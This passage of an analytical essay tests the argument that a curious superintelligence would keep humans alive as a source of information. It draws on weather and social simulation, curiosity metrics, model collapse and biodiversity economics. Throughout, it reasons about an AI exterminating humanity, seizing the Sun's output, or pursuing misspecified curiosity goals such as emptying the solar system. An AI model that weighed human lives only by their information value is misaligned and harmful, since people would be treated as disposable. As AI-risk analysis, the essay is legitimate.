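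Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the learned model FGN predicted positions better than the European physics-based model for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based model predicted more accurately.

Learned models do worst at reproducing how small errors grow. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows very fast at first and then spreads to larger scales. Physics-based models reproduce this butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was missing from all the learned weather models they trained on ordinary data. Chen and colleagues examined four other learned models, all started from the same day in June 2021. In all four, the spread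 between forecasts grew realistically at scales of thousands of kilometres. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the physics-based model's spread, and its spread stayed too small. The other three started with about the right spread.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the forecasts are so good because detail is missing. They trained twelve networks on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given all the variables at every time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks given only the slow variables at longer intervals. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with versions that jump 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days,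 while the 1-hour version showed fast error growth and gave useful forecasts for only 2 days. The 1-hour version also has to run 24 times as often to cover a day, so some of the loss may come from accumulated errors.

This helps the critic, because merging not only saves computing power but also removes the fast processes through which errors spread, while the network still learns their average effect. But it also helps the defender, because an AI that wanted to understand how a small disturbance becomes a storm would learn something false from the model that forecasts best.

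### People

The nearest equivalents for human behaviour are language models that stand in for people in surveys and experiments. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford published the best-known test, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, in 2024. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and asked the model to answer as that person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched the person's answer 69% of the time. People repeated their answers 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so Park's team put the model's accuracy at 85% of people's consistency with themselves. A model given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure.

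Language models can also predict the average results of experiments. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 survey experiments, with more than 100,000 participants in total, and asked it to estimate how people would respond to each version. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was about as high for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so memorization alone can't explain the result.

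Individuals are harder to predict. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) reports that people's answers correlated with their twins' at only about 0.2 on average, and that the twins varied less than the people did. This is compatible with Park's result, because if most people give the same answer to a question, a model can often be right without knowing how anyone differs from the majority.

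In other tests, the models get even the overall pattern wrong. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 dollars and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets 20 dollars extra. Most people ask for 17 or 18. Yuan Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that most language models chose 19 or 20, which suggests they reasoned fewer steps ahead than people do. A more capable model might reason more steps ahead but still not in the way a person does.

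People's survey answers are also much easier to predict than their lives. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected since the child's birth. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in outcomes such as eviction. They hardly improved on a simple formula with four variables. The language models in the later studies are stronger than anything the teams had, but even a better model can't predict an eviction that depends on an illness nobody has caught yet.

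The evidence on people is therefore similar to the evidence on gases, though the prediction errors are much larger. Human behaviour, averaged over a population, can often be predicted with very little computation. The models do worse the more a question concerns one person or that person's future. None of these tests covers the questions Dekan cares about most, such as what a society will invent or believe in fifty years.

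### Ecosystems

Ecologists have also built models that group many organisms together. One is the Madingley model, which Michael Harfoot and colleagues described in 2014 and which covers the whole planet. Instead of species, it represents plants as stocks of leaf or plankton, and animals as cohorts of similar size and way of life, such as small warm-blooded plant-eaters. The animals in a cohort eat, grow, breed, move and die by the same rules. The model produces food webs in which the total mass of plants, plant-eaters and predators is broadly realistic in many parts of the world. It leaves out bacteria, and it could never show that a particular valley contains a species of beetle found nowhere else.

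A laboratory experiment suggests why a model that groups species together can work. In 2018, Joshua Goldford and colleagues grew communities of microbes from soil and plants on a single source of food, moving a small sample of each to fresh food every two days. The surviving species differed from one community to the next, but the communities looked much alike when the researchers counted families of bacteria instead of species. The available food seemed to determine which kinds of metabolism could persist, while chance and the starting mixture determined which species carried them out.

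The population of an individual species can be as unpredictable as the weather. Elisa Benincà and colleagues kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for more than six years and counted them twice a week. Conditions in the tank stayed the same, but the numbers of each species kept rising and falling by factors of hundreds or thousands. In 2008, the team reported that these changes could not be predicted more than 15 to 30 days ahead. A later study found signs of chaos in about a third of 172 records of animal and plant populations.

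An AI could use a coarse-grained model to predict roughly how much life a lake will support, and perhaps which families of microbes will live there, but not which species will be common next year. The model also would not include the details of organisms that nobody has yet examined. For example, a model that merges all small beetles into one cohort contains no information about their venom. Ecosystems are probably the defender's best case against simplified models, although this is partly because scientists have recorded so little of what lives in them.

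### Details that turn out to matter

Dekan answers the critic that coarse models work until something rare and small makes them wrong. An experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 shows how well such a model can work and how it can fail. He put the same strain of *E. coli* bacteria into twelve flasks and let the twelve populations evolve separately. Their growth rates rose over the generations along much the same curve, and a formula fitted to the early generations predicted the later ones well. But after about 31,500 generations, the bacteria in one flask began to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start but that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. That population then grew several times larger.

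Lenski's team had frozen samples of the bacteria, so they could restart evolution from earlier points. Samples from the first 15,000 generations never produced the new ability, but some later ones did. An earlier mutation with no obvious importance had apparently made it possible. A model that tracked only growth rates would have treated bacteria with and without this mutation as identical, and the growth curve would not have shown that the difference mattered.

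The automata show why this problem is hard to avoid. Israeli and Goldenfeld could prove that rule 128 is a faithful model of merged rule 146 because they had the complete original rule and could check every case. Nobody has the complete rule for a society, so an AI could only check that merging two kinds of people, or two kinds of bacteria, had made no difference so far.

The critic's best answer is that large changes often give warning. Sornette and Osorio call some extreme events "dragon-kings" because distinct mechanisms produce them, such as the feedback between rising prices and new buyers in a financial bubble. They reject the idea that extreme events are "black swans", which differ from small events only in size and so can't be foreseen. Sornette describes warning signs in many kinds of system, which recover more slowly from disturbances and fluctuate more widely as they approach a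 sudden change.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested such signs in a small lake in the American Midwest by gradually adding predatory fish until the food web changed. In 2011, they reported that the signs had appeared more than a year before the change was complete. Sornette also says that his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of falls in the Chinese stock market. He is reporting his own successes, and a fair test would also include the false alarms.

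Even reliable warning signs would only partly answer Dekan. Sornette accepts that they don't give the exact moment of a change. They also don't describe what comes afterwards. A sociologist could have noticed in 1500 that the western Church was under strain without being able to write Luther's theses. A model that averages people together will rarely be enough for an AI that wants to know the content of human inventions and ideas, not just when they are likely to appear.

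### Whether a calibrated model still needs the original

Every successful model described here needed data from the thing it imitates. The weather models needed decades of observations, and Park's simulated people needed two-hour interviews with real people. This bears on the dispute between Dekan and a commenter on *AI Needs Us?* over whether an AI could do without humans once it had calibrated its simulations. They may both be right, but only about different kinds of information.

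Research on models trained on their own output seems at first to support Dekan. If one person in a thousand has an unusual habit, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who has it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the habit will have no data on it, and neither will any later model trained only on the first one's output. Each generation can lose other rare behaviours in the same way, and nothing restores them.

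Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each new version on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Because rare events disappear first, such a model would stop representing the very things that Dekan thinks an AI would miss.

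The collapse depends on throwing the original data away. When Shumailov's team kept a tenth of it in each generation, the model got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding each generation's output to the existing data, instead of replacing it, can prevent the collapse. For a simple statistical model with error e after training on real data, replacement gives an error of about n × e after n generations. With accumulation, the error never exceeds e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 1.64e. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues replied that even 1% of artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, so the question isn't completely settled. But an AI could destroy humanity and still keep everything humans had ever written or recorded, so this research gives it a reason to preserve those records but not the people.

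In some subjects, a model needs no data from the real world. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing against itself. The rules determine who has won, so it could learn from the result of every game. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a proof. An AI has no comparable way to check whether a simulated teenager has behaved like a real one. It would have to compare simulated people with records or with living people, unless it simulated them in full detail from physical laws it could trust, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

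How long the AI would need living people for this depends on whether they keep changing. The laws of physics don't change, so a learned weather model still works in years outside its training data. It needs fresh observations to start each forecast, though, because without them it can soon describe only typical weather for the season. People change more than physical laws do. A model of American households calibrated in 1990 would not have included smartphones, and it might have described family life in 2020 badly even with perfect information about who lived where.

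The AI could also never be sure that it had finished calibrating. If a model passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Even after 300 years of correct yearly forecasts, the model could still have a serious failure once a century. The AI could speed this up by testing many towns or islands separately, but a change that sweeps through the whole world, such as the printing press or a new religion, gives it only one test at a time.

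Dekan therefore has the stronger argument about how good the model can get. The commenter can still reply that the model's failures matter only while people are alive. If the AI killed everyone, the real history would stop, and no later event could contradict its simulations. It would lose the chance to find out what people would have done, but it would keep them alive for that reason only if it cared enough about finding out.

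## What an information-seeking AI would want to know

An AI might care about what people would have done because it values learning for its own sake, as premise 1 says, or because it needs the knowledge for some other purpose. Premise 4 requires that the AI learn more from humans than from anything else it could do with the same resources. Both premises depend on what "information" means, and humans are worth studying under some of the definitions researchers have proposed but not others.

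### Learning without curiosity

In his note to *AI Needs Us?*, Dekan reasons that a superintelligence will have solved most of its instrumental goals, so learning may be what remains. But instrumental goals are means to an end, and a machine that has solved them still has that end to pursue. A machine that wants to build bridges will still build them after it has learned everything useful about bridges. Dekan also says that knowledge brings power, which makes learning itself an instrumental goal.

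Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of argument in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page on their book's website. They argue that a superintelligence could test hypotheses and learn about the world without anything like curiosity, just as chess programs beat people without the dedication and drive to win that human players need.

Knowledge used as a means to an end is worth only as much as it improves the AI's decisions, so a fact that couldn't change a decision is worth nothing. Suppose an AI has to choose between two designs for a power station. The first will produce 100 units of energy, and the second will produce either 90 or 120, with equal probability. Without more information, the AI would choose the second, for an average of 105. If it could learn beforehand what the second would produce, it would always pick the better design and average 110.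 The information is therefore worth five units.

By this standard, much of what an AI could learn about humans would lose its value once they were dead. For example, whether people will try to switch the AI off matters only while they still can. One commenter on Dekan's post suggested that information about humans might have a more lasting use, because an AI might want to predict other AIs it could meet in space and the civilisations that built them. Humanity is the only example available. But such an AI would want to know how such civilisations usually behave, so a wide range of typical histories would help it more than humanity's particular history.

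Premise 1 could still be true of an AI that somebody deliberately made curious, as Musk hopes to do. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubts in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that anyone knows how to do this. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many goals produce the same behaviour in training. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test by uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would make the world more complicated to study.

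Musk argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that an AI has to seek the truth to invent anything that works, because technology based on false physics will fail. Patel pointed out that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany made real discoveries. An AI could be just as rigorous about physics and not care what happens to people.

### Surprise, information and progress

Curiosity is badly defined in Alexander's example of the AI with the empty solar system, and researchers have tried to define it better. Three of their definitions can each be tested on a television tuned to no channel, the digits of pi and a human society.

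The simplest measure is prediction error, or surprise. If an AI thought an event had probability p, seeing it happen gives the AI log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin yields one bit per toss, however many tosses the AI has already seen. An AI that sought surprise would therefore never leave a source of pure noise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this the "noisy TV" problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

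Human society does badly if the AI measures information by surprise. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits per second, with little difference between languages. If eight billion people talked at once without pausing, they would produce about 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second. A screen of 640 by 480 dots, each randomly black or white thirty times a second, produces about nine million, so about 34,000 such screens would match everyone talking at once. People do more than talk, but if the AI also counted the motion of the molecules in their bodies, it could get the same kind of surprise from a bucket of water. The digits of pi are as surprising as noise until the AI computes them. Each one carries about 3.3 bits, the same as a roll of a ten-sided die.

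Information gain measures how much an observation changes the AI's beliefs about how the world works. The AI assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, updates the probabilities by Bayesian inference, and scores the change. The usual score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each hypothesis's new probability by log₂ of the new probability over the old one, then adds up the results. Suppose the AI thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be weighted so that it lands heads three times in four. On average, the next toss carries about 0.95 bits of surprise but only 0.05 bits of information about which coin it is. The rest is noise that would remain even if the AI knew which coin it was. The AI can expect to gain no more than one bit in total, however many times it tosses the coin, because it started with only two equally likely hypotheses.

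The AI researcher Laurent Orseau has built mathematical models of agents that seek only to learn. His *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* described an agent whose goal is to explore its world completely, but it worked only in worlds without chance. He conceded in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that in other worlds it "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that the agent maximises surprise, so noise distracts it from working out which world it is in. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced surprise with information gain. They showed that the new agent does not count noise as information and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

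Their agent also avoids traps it could never escape. In the interview, Orseau explained that an agent that only wanted to predict everything might jump into a trap where every observation was the same, since it could then predict perfectly. His agents see no value in this. They would also have no reason to empty the solar system, because they want to gain knowledge and an empty solar system would leave them little to learn.

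This agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power, and it would quickly lose interest in the digits of pi. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its observations and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, halving it for each extra bit. If the shortest program for pi is 1,000 bits long, that program becomes a better explanation than pure chance after about 300 digits. A few digits later, the agent is almost certain of it and can learn almost nothing from the rest. It would lose interest in the centre column of rule 30 after about a thousand cells, whether or not there is a shortcut for computing it.

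A human society would hold the agent's attention for longer, because the agent would have so many hypotheses to test. How much longer depends on how it treats chance. If it only wants to know what laws govern societies, then which sperm reached which egg is noise, and it learns little from humanity's particular history once it knows the odds. If it also wants to know particular facts, such as where every molecule was, each accident of history becomes informative again, but so does every flicker of the television. The agent would prefer humanity's accidents to the television's only if its questions gave priority to facts about people, and nothing in the definition of information gain requires that.

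Schmidhuber's own proposal is to reward progress. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. The agent is interested in how fast its descriptions improve, so "known beauty is boring". It makes no progress on noise, because noise can't be compressed. A million digits of pi take up 3.3 million bits until the agent recognises them and replaces them with a program of a few thousand bits, which earns it a very large reward, but only once. An agent observing a society could keep discovering regularities in grammar, prices, kinship or disease until there were none left that it could find.

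An agent like this has to decide what to study before it knows what it will find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and they found the same trend in experiments with three kinds of simple program, including rule 110. Their theorem is about how much further one can compress a fixed body of data, so it doesn't show that an AI would give up on humanity after a long spell without discoveries. Living people keep producing new data, and Dekan thinks an AI would miss that data.

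A more serious difficulty is that compression progress is easy to manufacture. Schmidhuber proposed it as a goal for AI at a conference in 2009, and Yudkowsky suggested how an AI might pursue it. A device encrypts a long string of 1s with a secret key, shows the AI the result, which looks random, and then reveals the key. The AI can now compress a billion bits to a few thousand. The device can then pick another key and start again. An ordinary processor can encrypt billions of bits per second, so no human society could provide compression progress as quickly. A designer could prevent this by rewarding only discoveries that help with other data, but would then have to say which other data matter.

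### Facts and their consequences

Orseau's agent stops seeking digits of pi because it can predict them without having to calculate them. It has empirical uncertainty (not knowing facts that only observation can settle) but no logical uncertainty (not knowing what follows from the facts and rules it already has). Real AIs have both. In the example of the town that uses the colour of a rule 30 cell to decide about its bridge, the cell's colour is a logical question, and whether the townspeople will keep their word is an empirical one.

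An agent with unlimited computing power that knew a deterministic process's exact rule and present state would learn nothing by watching it, even if the process was irreducible. Irreducibility therefore matters only to agents with limited computing power. That includes every AI anyone could build, so this point doesn't refute Dekan's argument, but irreducibility supports the argument less than he supposes. It explains why the AI would have unanswered logical questions, but the AI can work on those with any computer and needs real people only for the empirical questions.

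That leaves the possibility that watching people would save an AI work. People, other organisms and evolution have already done an enormous amount of computation, and an AI could read off the results instead of repeating it. Bennett's logical depth, which he set out in 1988, measures this as the number of steps needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. A million coin tosses are shallow because the shortest program contains them and simply prints them, and a million 7s are shallow because their short program finishes quickly. One of Bennett's examples is a table of the positions of the Moon and planets. A reader could calculate the whole table from the laws of motion and a few starting figures, so it contains little information in the usual sense, but it is valuable because it spares the reader the calculation.

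Living things are probably very deep. A beetle's genome contains the results of billions of years of trial and error. Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something deep, so even a superintelligence couldn't quickly produce something as deep as the biosphere from a short description. Dekan could use this result, because it gives an AI a reason to value what already exists over what it could rapidly make. However, "fast" here refers to the number of steps, and a machine may complete those much sooner than evolution did.

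But depth is a property of the finished result, so a copy of a genome is as deep as the original. An AI that valued depth would want to read the beetle's DNA first, and would then have little reason to keep the beetle. If rule 30 has no shortcut, a planet full of computers running it would create more depth than another thousand years of human history.

### Structure that a limited mind can find

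A measure that rewarded neither noise nor sheer calculation would suit the defender better. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose one that takes the observer's limits into account. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(x)),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and x is the data. The second term is the surprise that remains when the observer uses that program. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure is worth learning for an observer with that much time.

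Random data have almost no epiplexity, because no program can improve on a short one that treats every outcome as equally likely. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of pseudorandom numbers good enough for cryptography. A simple program generates these numbers, but an observer with limited time can't tell them from noise. The digits of pi should also have very little epiplexity. An observer with time to compute them needs only a short program, and one without the time probably can't do better than guessing.

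They also trained language models on three cellular automata. Each model was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to make perfect predictions. Under rule 30, they made no progress at all. Epiplexity was high only for rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide and interact, and there the models improved slowly for as long as the training went on.

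The result for rule 30 is a problem for an argument based on irreducibility. Of the three, rule 30 is the standard candidate for a process with no shortcut, yet the models learned nothing from it. The valuable data came from a process that was partly predictable. If human beings are worth studying by this measure, it is because they have patterns that an observer can find with effort. An observer would learn no more from a society as unpredictable as rule 30 in every detail than from random noise.

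Human beings do seem to have such patterns. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, records of chess games and small photographs. The text had the highest epiplexity and the photographs had the lowest, because more than 99% of the information in the photographs was random. So the defender can at least point to a well-defined measure on which things humans produce score higher than both noise and pi.

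The same measure can be used to estimate roughly how long an AI would stay interested. With ample computing power, the estimated structure in a body of data grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where D is the amount of data and β describes how quickly the model's errors shrink with more data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put β at about 0.28 for language models in 2022. At that value, ten times as much text would contain only about five times as much structure. An AI could always learn more from more human writing, but it would learn less from each additional page. This estimate extrapolates from today's neural networks, and a superintelligence might learn very differently.

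Too much computing power can also keep an observer from finding structure. As the models trained on rule 54 got more computing power, they learned more about its moving patterns, and epiplexity rose. Then it fell abruptly, apparently because the models had enough computing power to run the rule one step at a time and no longer needed the patterns. An AI that could simulate people from the laws of physics might find little structure in them for the same reason. Finzi and colleagues think that simulating natural data this way would take more computation than any physically possible observer could do, and the energy needed to simulate one brain atom by atom supports their view.

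Knowing the rules can have a similar effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets and observes that a simulated market can teach a learner a great deal, but that the structure available to learn can collapse if the learner also has the simulator's code. An AI that wrote its own simulation of humanity might therefore learn less from it than an outsider would, but it could still learn something. AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess and still needed megabytes of memory to store what it learned by playing. An AI that can learn from worlds it creates does not depend on humans for structure, which is a problem for premise 4.

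### From pi to lizard-people

The commenter who brought up the digits of pi objected that Dekan's argument proves too much, since it would apply to every endless calculation. The objection works against an AI that seeks surprise or logical depth, but not against one that seeks information gain, compression progress or epiplexity, because further digits soon add nothing by those measures.

Dekan replied that an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things to become superintelligent. But a system need not value what it learned from in training. AlphaZero became strong by playing against ever stronger versions of itself, which doesn't imply that it wants strong opponents. "Complexity" is also ambiguous. In Kolmogorov's sense, which Dekan uses earlier in his post, random noise is more complex than humans, and Alexander warns that an AI using such a definition might eventually replace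 people with noise. And if the complexity has to keep increasing, the AI would presumably lose interest in humans at some point.

The objection is also stronger with a better example than pi. Mathematics and the artificial worlds that an AI could create from simple rules contain an unlimited number of hard, structured problems that differ from one another. The AI could explore them with computers made from the atoms in human bodies. To rule this out, a defender has to explain why the AI would prefer human structure to every other kind.

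Patel pressed Musk on what else an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that it needs "scope" as well as scale, so many copies of one robot would add little. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Musk did not explain why humans would still stand out among them.

His appeal to variety is stronger than it sounds, though. Suppose that what an AI learns from each kind of thing grows with the logarithm of the resources it devotes to that kind, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The AI would then learn most by dividing its resources equally among all the kinds. Since the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, an AI that controlled all of that output could study about two billion kinds of thing before humanity's equal share was too small to keep the planet in sunlight. But a superintelligence could probably invent more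 kinds than that. If it had to devote some minimum amount of power to each kind before learning anything, it would begin with those from which it learned most per watt.

Alexander doesn't know whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, but he suspects that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI would find the lizard-people more appealing. He also thinks that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that people would find very dull but that scores far higher than humans do. Yudkowsky's encryption device is a superstimulus for compression progress, and the detuned television is one for surprise. An AI might also decide that the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

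A commenter on Dekan's post pointed out that the most interesting things are those somebody creates to be interesting, and nobody designed humanity for that purpose. So for almost any goal that doesn't refer to humanity or the past, a superintelligence could make something better than what already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* (If Anyone Builds It). They compare an AI that loves truth with one that loves symmetry. Humans are symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels, but the same atoms could form far more symmetrical objects. Likewise, they argue, humans come nowhere near the maximum on any concrete measure of truth-seeking.

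They don't prove this, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it for every measure, but the measures considered here support them. Televisions produce more surprise than people do, computers produce depth faster, and an encryption device yields more compression progress. Human writing has more epiplexity than photographs or chess games, but nobody has compared it with what a superintelligence could design to be instructive.

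The exception is a goal that is specifically about humanity. If an AI wants to know where this humanity will go, as Musk suggested, then lizard-people can't substitute for actual humans. A defender of premise 4 would therefore have to show that the AI is curious about this humanity in particular, and that it will stay curious even once it learns less from each new year of history than from the one before.

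Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, and some researchers already use language models to judge which problems are interesting, on the theory that the models have absorbed human taste. An AI developed from such a system might keep the human fascination with other humans. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that human taste would guide an AI reliably, because what helps a human learn may not help a machine with a different design and different knowledge. But that gives the AI a reason to change its tastes only if it cares more about learning efficiently than about the things it finds interesting.

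The defender can also appeal to the AI's uncertainty about what people might teach it. Killing humanity is irreversible, but the atoms will still be there later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be better to delay an irreversible step if new information might change the decision. An AI that could use the whole Sun might see only a one-in-a-million chance that people would ever teach it something important. If that lesson were worth a thousandth of everything else the AI did, the chance of learning it would be worth a billionth of the total, about twice the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth.

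This argument requires only that humans take few resources to keep and are impossible to replace, not that they are the most interesting thing in the universe. But it works best for an AI that has already spread beyond the Earth, and it applies equally to anything else that can't be replaced, including the untouched surface of Mars. It also gives the AI a reason to keep only as much of humanity as it might later want to consult.

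## How much of the living world would have to be kept

An AI that wants to continue learning from people still has to decide how many to keep and how they should live. Premise 5 is that getting the information requires keeping humans and ecosystems running much as they are. Even if the other four premises hold, so that the AI needs some real process that no simulation can replace, it could still choose among at least five policies.

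| Policy | What the AI would still have | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything running | The particular history of this humanity, all living species and the rarest events | The use of the Earth for anything else |
| Keep a reserve | Averages, common behaviour and some of the species | Most rare events, and anything that needs a large population |
| Run controlled experiments | Answers about causes | The history people would have made for themselves |
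| Store scans and genomes | The results of evolution and history so far | Everything that would have happened next |
| Keep nothing | The Earth's matter, and whatever the AI remembers | Any chance to check or add to what it remembers |

Dekan and Musk both hope the AI would leave everything running. But reserves, experiments and archives also yield information, and each would leave more of the Earth free for other uses.

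### Results and the process that makes them

A beetle's venom, the grammar of a language and a recipe for bread are results of past evolution and history. An AI could copy them once and keep the copy, which would not have to be large. Estimates of the number of species, excluding bacteria, range from about five million to thirty million. If there are ten million, with an average of a billion letters of DNA each, their genomes would take up about 2,500 terabytes at two bits per letter. That is two and a half times the memory that a functional simulation of one human brain might need. A record of every synapse in eight billion brains, at 1,000 terabytes per brain, would take about 6 × 10²⁵ bits. Stored at one bit per carbon atom, that record would weigh 1.3 kilograms.

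Nobody can make such a record today, and current methods of mapping synapses involve cutting the brain into thin slices, which the people would not survive. Archives also leave out whatever nobody thought to record. Gene banks store seeds for future plant breeders, yet breeders make little use of them. The economist Bonwoo Koo mentions one common explanation, that the banks hold too little information about their samples. If nobody has recorded how a plant copes with drought, somebody has to grow the seed to find out. An AI that had kept only the DNA sequence would have to make the plant first.

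An archive can't contain results that don't exist yet. An AI could restart a stored process, as Lenski's team did with its frozen bacteria, but those bacteria did not evolve the same way each time. A restart would give the AI another typical history, but it would not continue the particular one that ended on the day the AI made the archive. People would be harder to restart than bacteria. Frozen embryos could bring back the species, but the children would have no human parents and no living culture to grow up in. Machines would have to raise them, and the AI might learn little about earlier humanity from what they became.

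### How many people are enough

If the AI keeps a living population, it needs a larger one to observe rarer things. Estimating averages takes very few people. A random sample of 10,000 gives the share of people who hold an opinion to within about one percentage point, 95% of the time. For an evenly divided opinion, the margin of error is 0.98/√n for a sample of n people, and the size of the whole population hardly affects it. An AI that cared only about averages could therefore keep just one person in 800,000.

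Rare events are harder to observe in a small population. An event that happens to one person in a billion each year would occur about eight times a year among eight billion people, but only about once in a thousand years among a million. If the AI watched only a million people for a century, it would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the event at all.

Each person has about sixty mutations that neither parent had, so the eight billion people alive today have nearly 500 billion in total. Only about nine billion different single-letter changes to the human genome are possible. Most of the changes that a person can survive therefore probably exist in somebody alive now, on average in about fifty people. The new mutations in a population of a million would cover less than 1% of these changes.

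An AI couldn't fully make up for a small population by watching it for longer, because what people do depends on the society around them. If each person's life were independent of everyone else's, a million people over 8,000 years would produce as many rare events as eight billion people do in one year. But someone with a one-in-a-billion talent for designing microchips will design none in a society too small to have a chip factory. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a small population can even cause a society to lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia its few thousand people stopped making bone tools and fitted winter clothing. Henrich's explanation is that a small group has fewer expert makers to learn from, so copying errors build up. Other researchers think the Tasmanians may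 have had less need for such things.

If Henrich is right, a reserve of a few thousand people would mislead an AI about what larger societies do, however long it watched. This is good evidence for keeping many people, though not obviously for keeping eight billion. People invented the printing press, calculus and the steam engine when the world's population was under a billion.

### What one more species is worth

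Drug companies search wild species for useful chemicals, so economists have estimated what a species is worth as a source of information. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper limit on the value of one additional species and found it modest. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* explains why with the example of caffeine, which both tea and coffee contain. When many species make a useful chemical, a researcher who loses one can turn to another, and when a chemical is so rare that a second source is unlikely, a species picked at random probably won't contain it.

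The value of the last species to one search is

(pR − c)(1 − p)ᴺ,

where p is the chance that a test succeeds, R is the payoff, c is the cost of a test and N is the number of other species. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures that Simpson and his co-authors used. A success is worth $450 million, a test costs $3,600, and each of 250,000 plant species has 12 chances in a million of success. A test then brings in $5,400 on average and yields a profit of $1,800. But the last species matters only if all the others have failed, and the chance of that is about 5%, so it is worth about $90. With ten or eleven searches every year, and future profits discounted at 10% a year, this comes to about $9,400 per species.

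Ecologists relate the number of species to the area of land with a rule of thumb called the species–area curve. The number of species grows with the area raised to a power of about 0.25, so the last hectare adds only a quarter as many species as the average hectare. Western Ecuador, the richest area in the study, has 8.75 plant species found nowhere else for every thousand hectares, and a hectare there is worth about $21 to drug companies.

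By the same formula, all 250,000 species together are worth about $143 million to each search, more than a million times as much as the last species. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare this with the old paradox that water is vital but much cheaper than diamonds, which nobody needs. The price of water reflects the value of one more litre, not the value of the whole supply.

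An AI deciding whether to destroy the biosphere would have to consider the $143 million, not the $90 that one species is worth. The low value of one species therefore doesn't justify keeping nothing, but it does weaken the case for keeping everything. In this model, half the species retain 82% of the value of a search, because they would probably still include a success. According to the species–area curve, a sixteenth of the land is enough to keep half the species.

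The curve probably makes small reserves look better than they are. In 1986 a dam in Venezuela turned forested hilltops into islands, some of them too small for large predators. John Terborgh and colleagues reported in 2001 that leaf-eating ants, iguanas and howler monkeys were 10 to 100 times as common on these small islands as on the mainland, and that few young trees survived there. An AI that kept only fragments like these would still have real ecosystems to study, but they would differ from the original ones.

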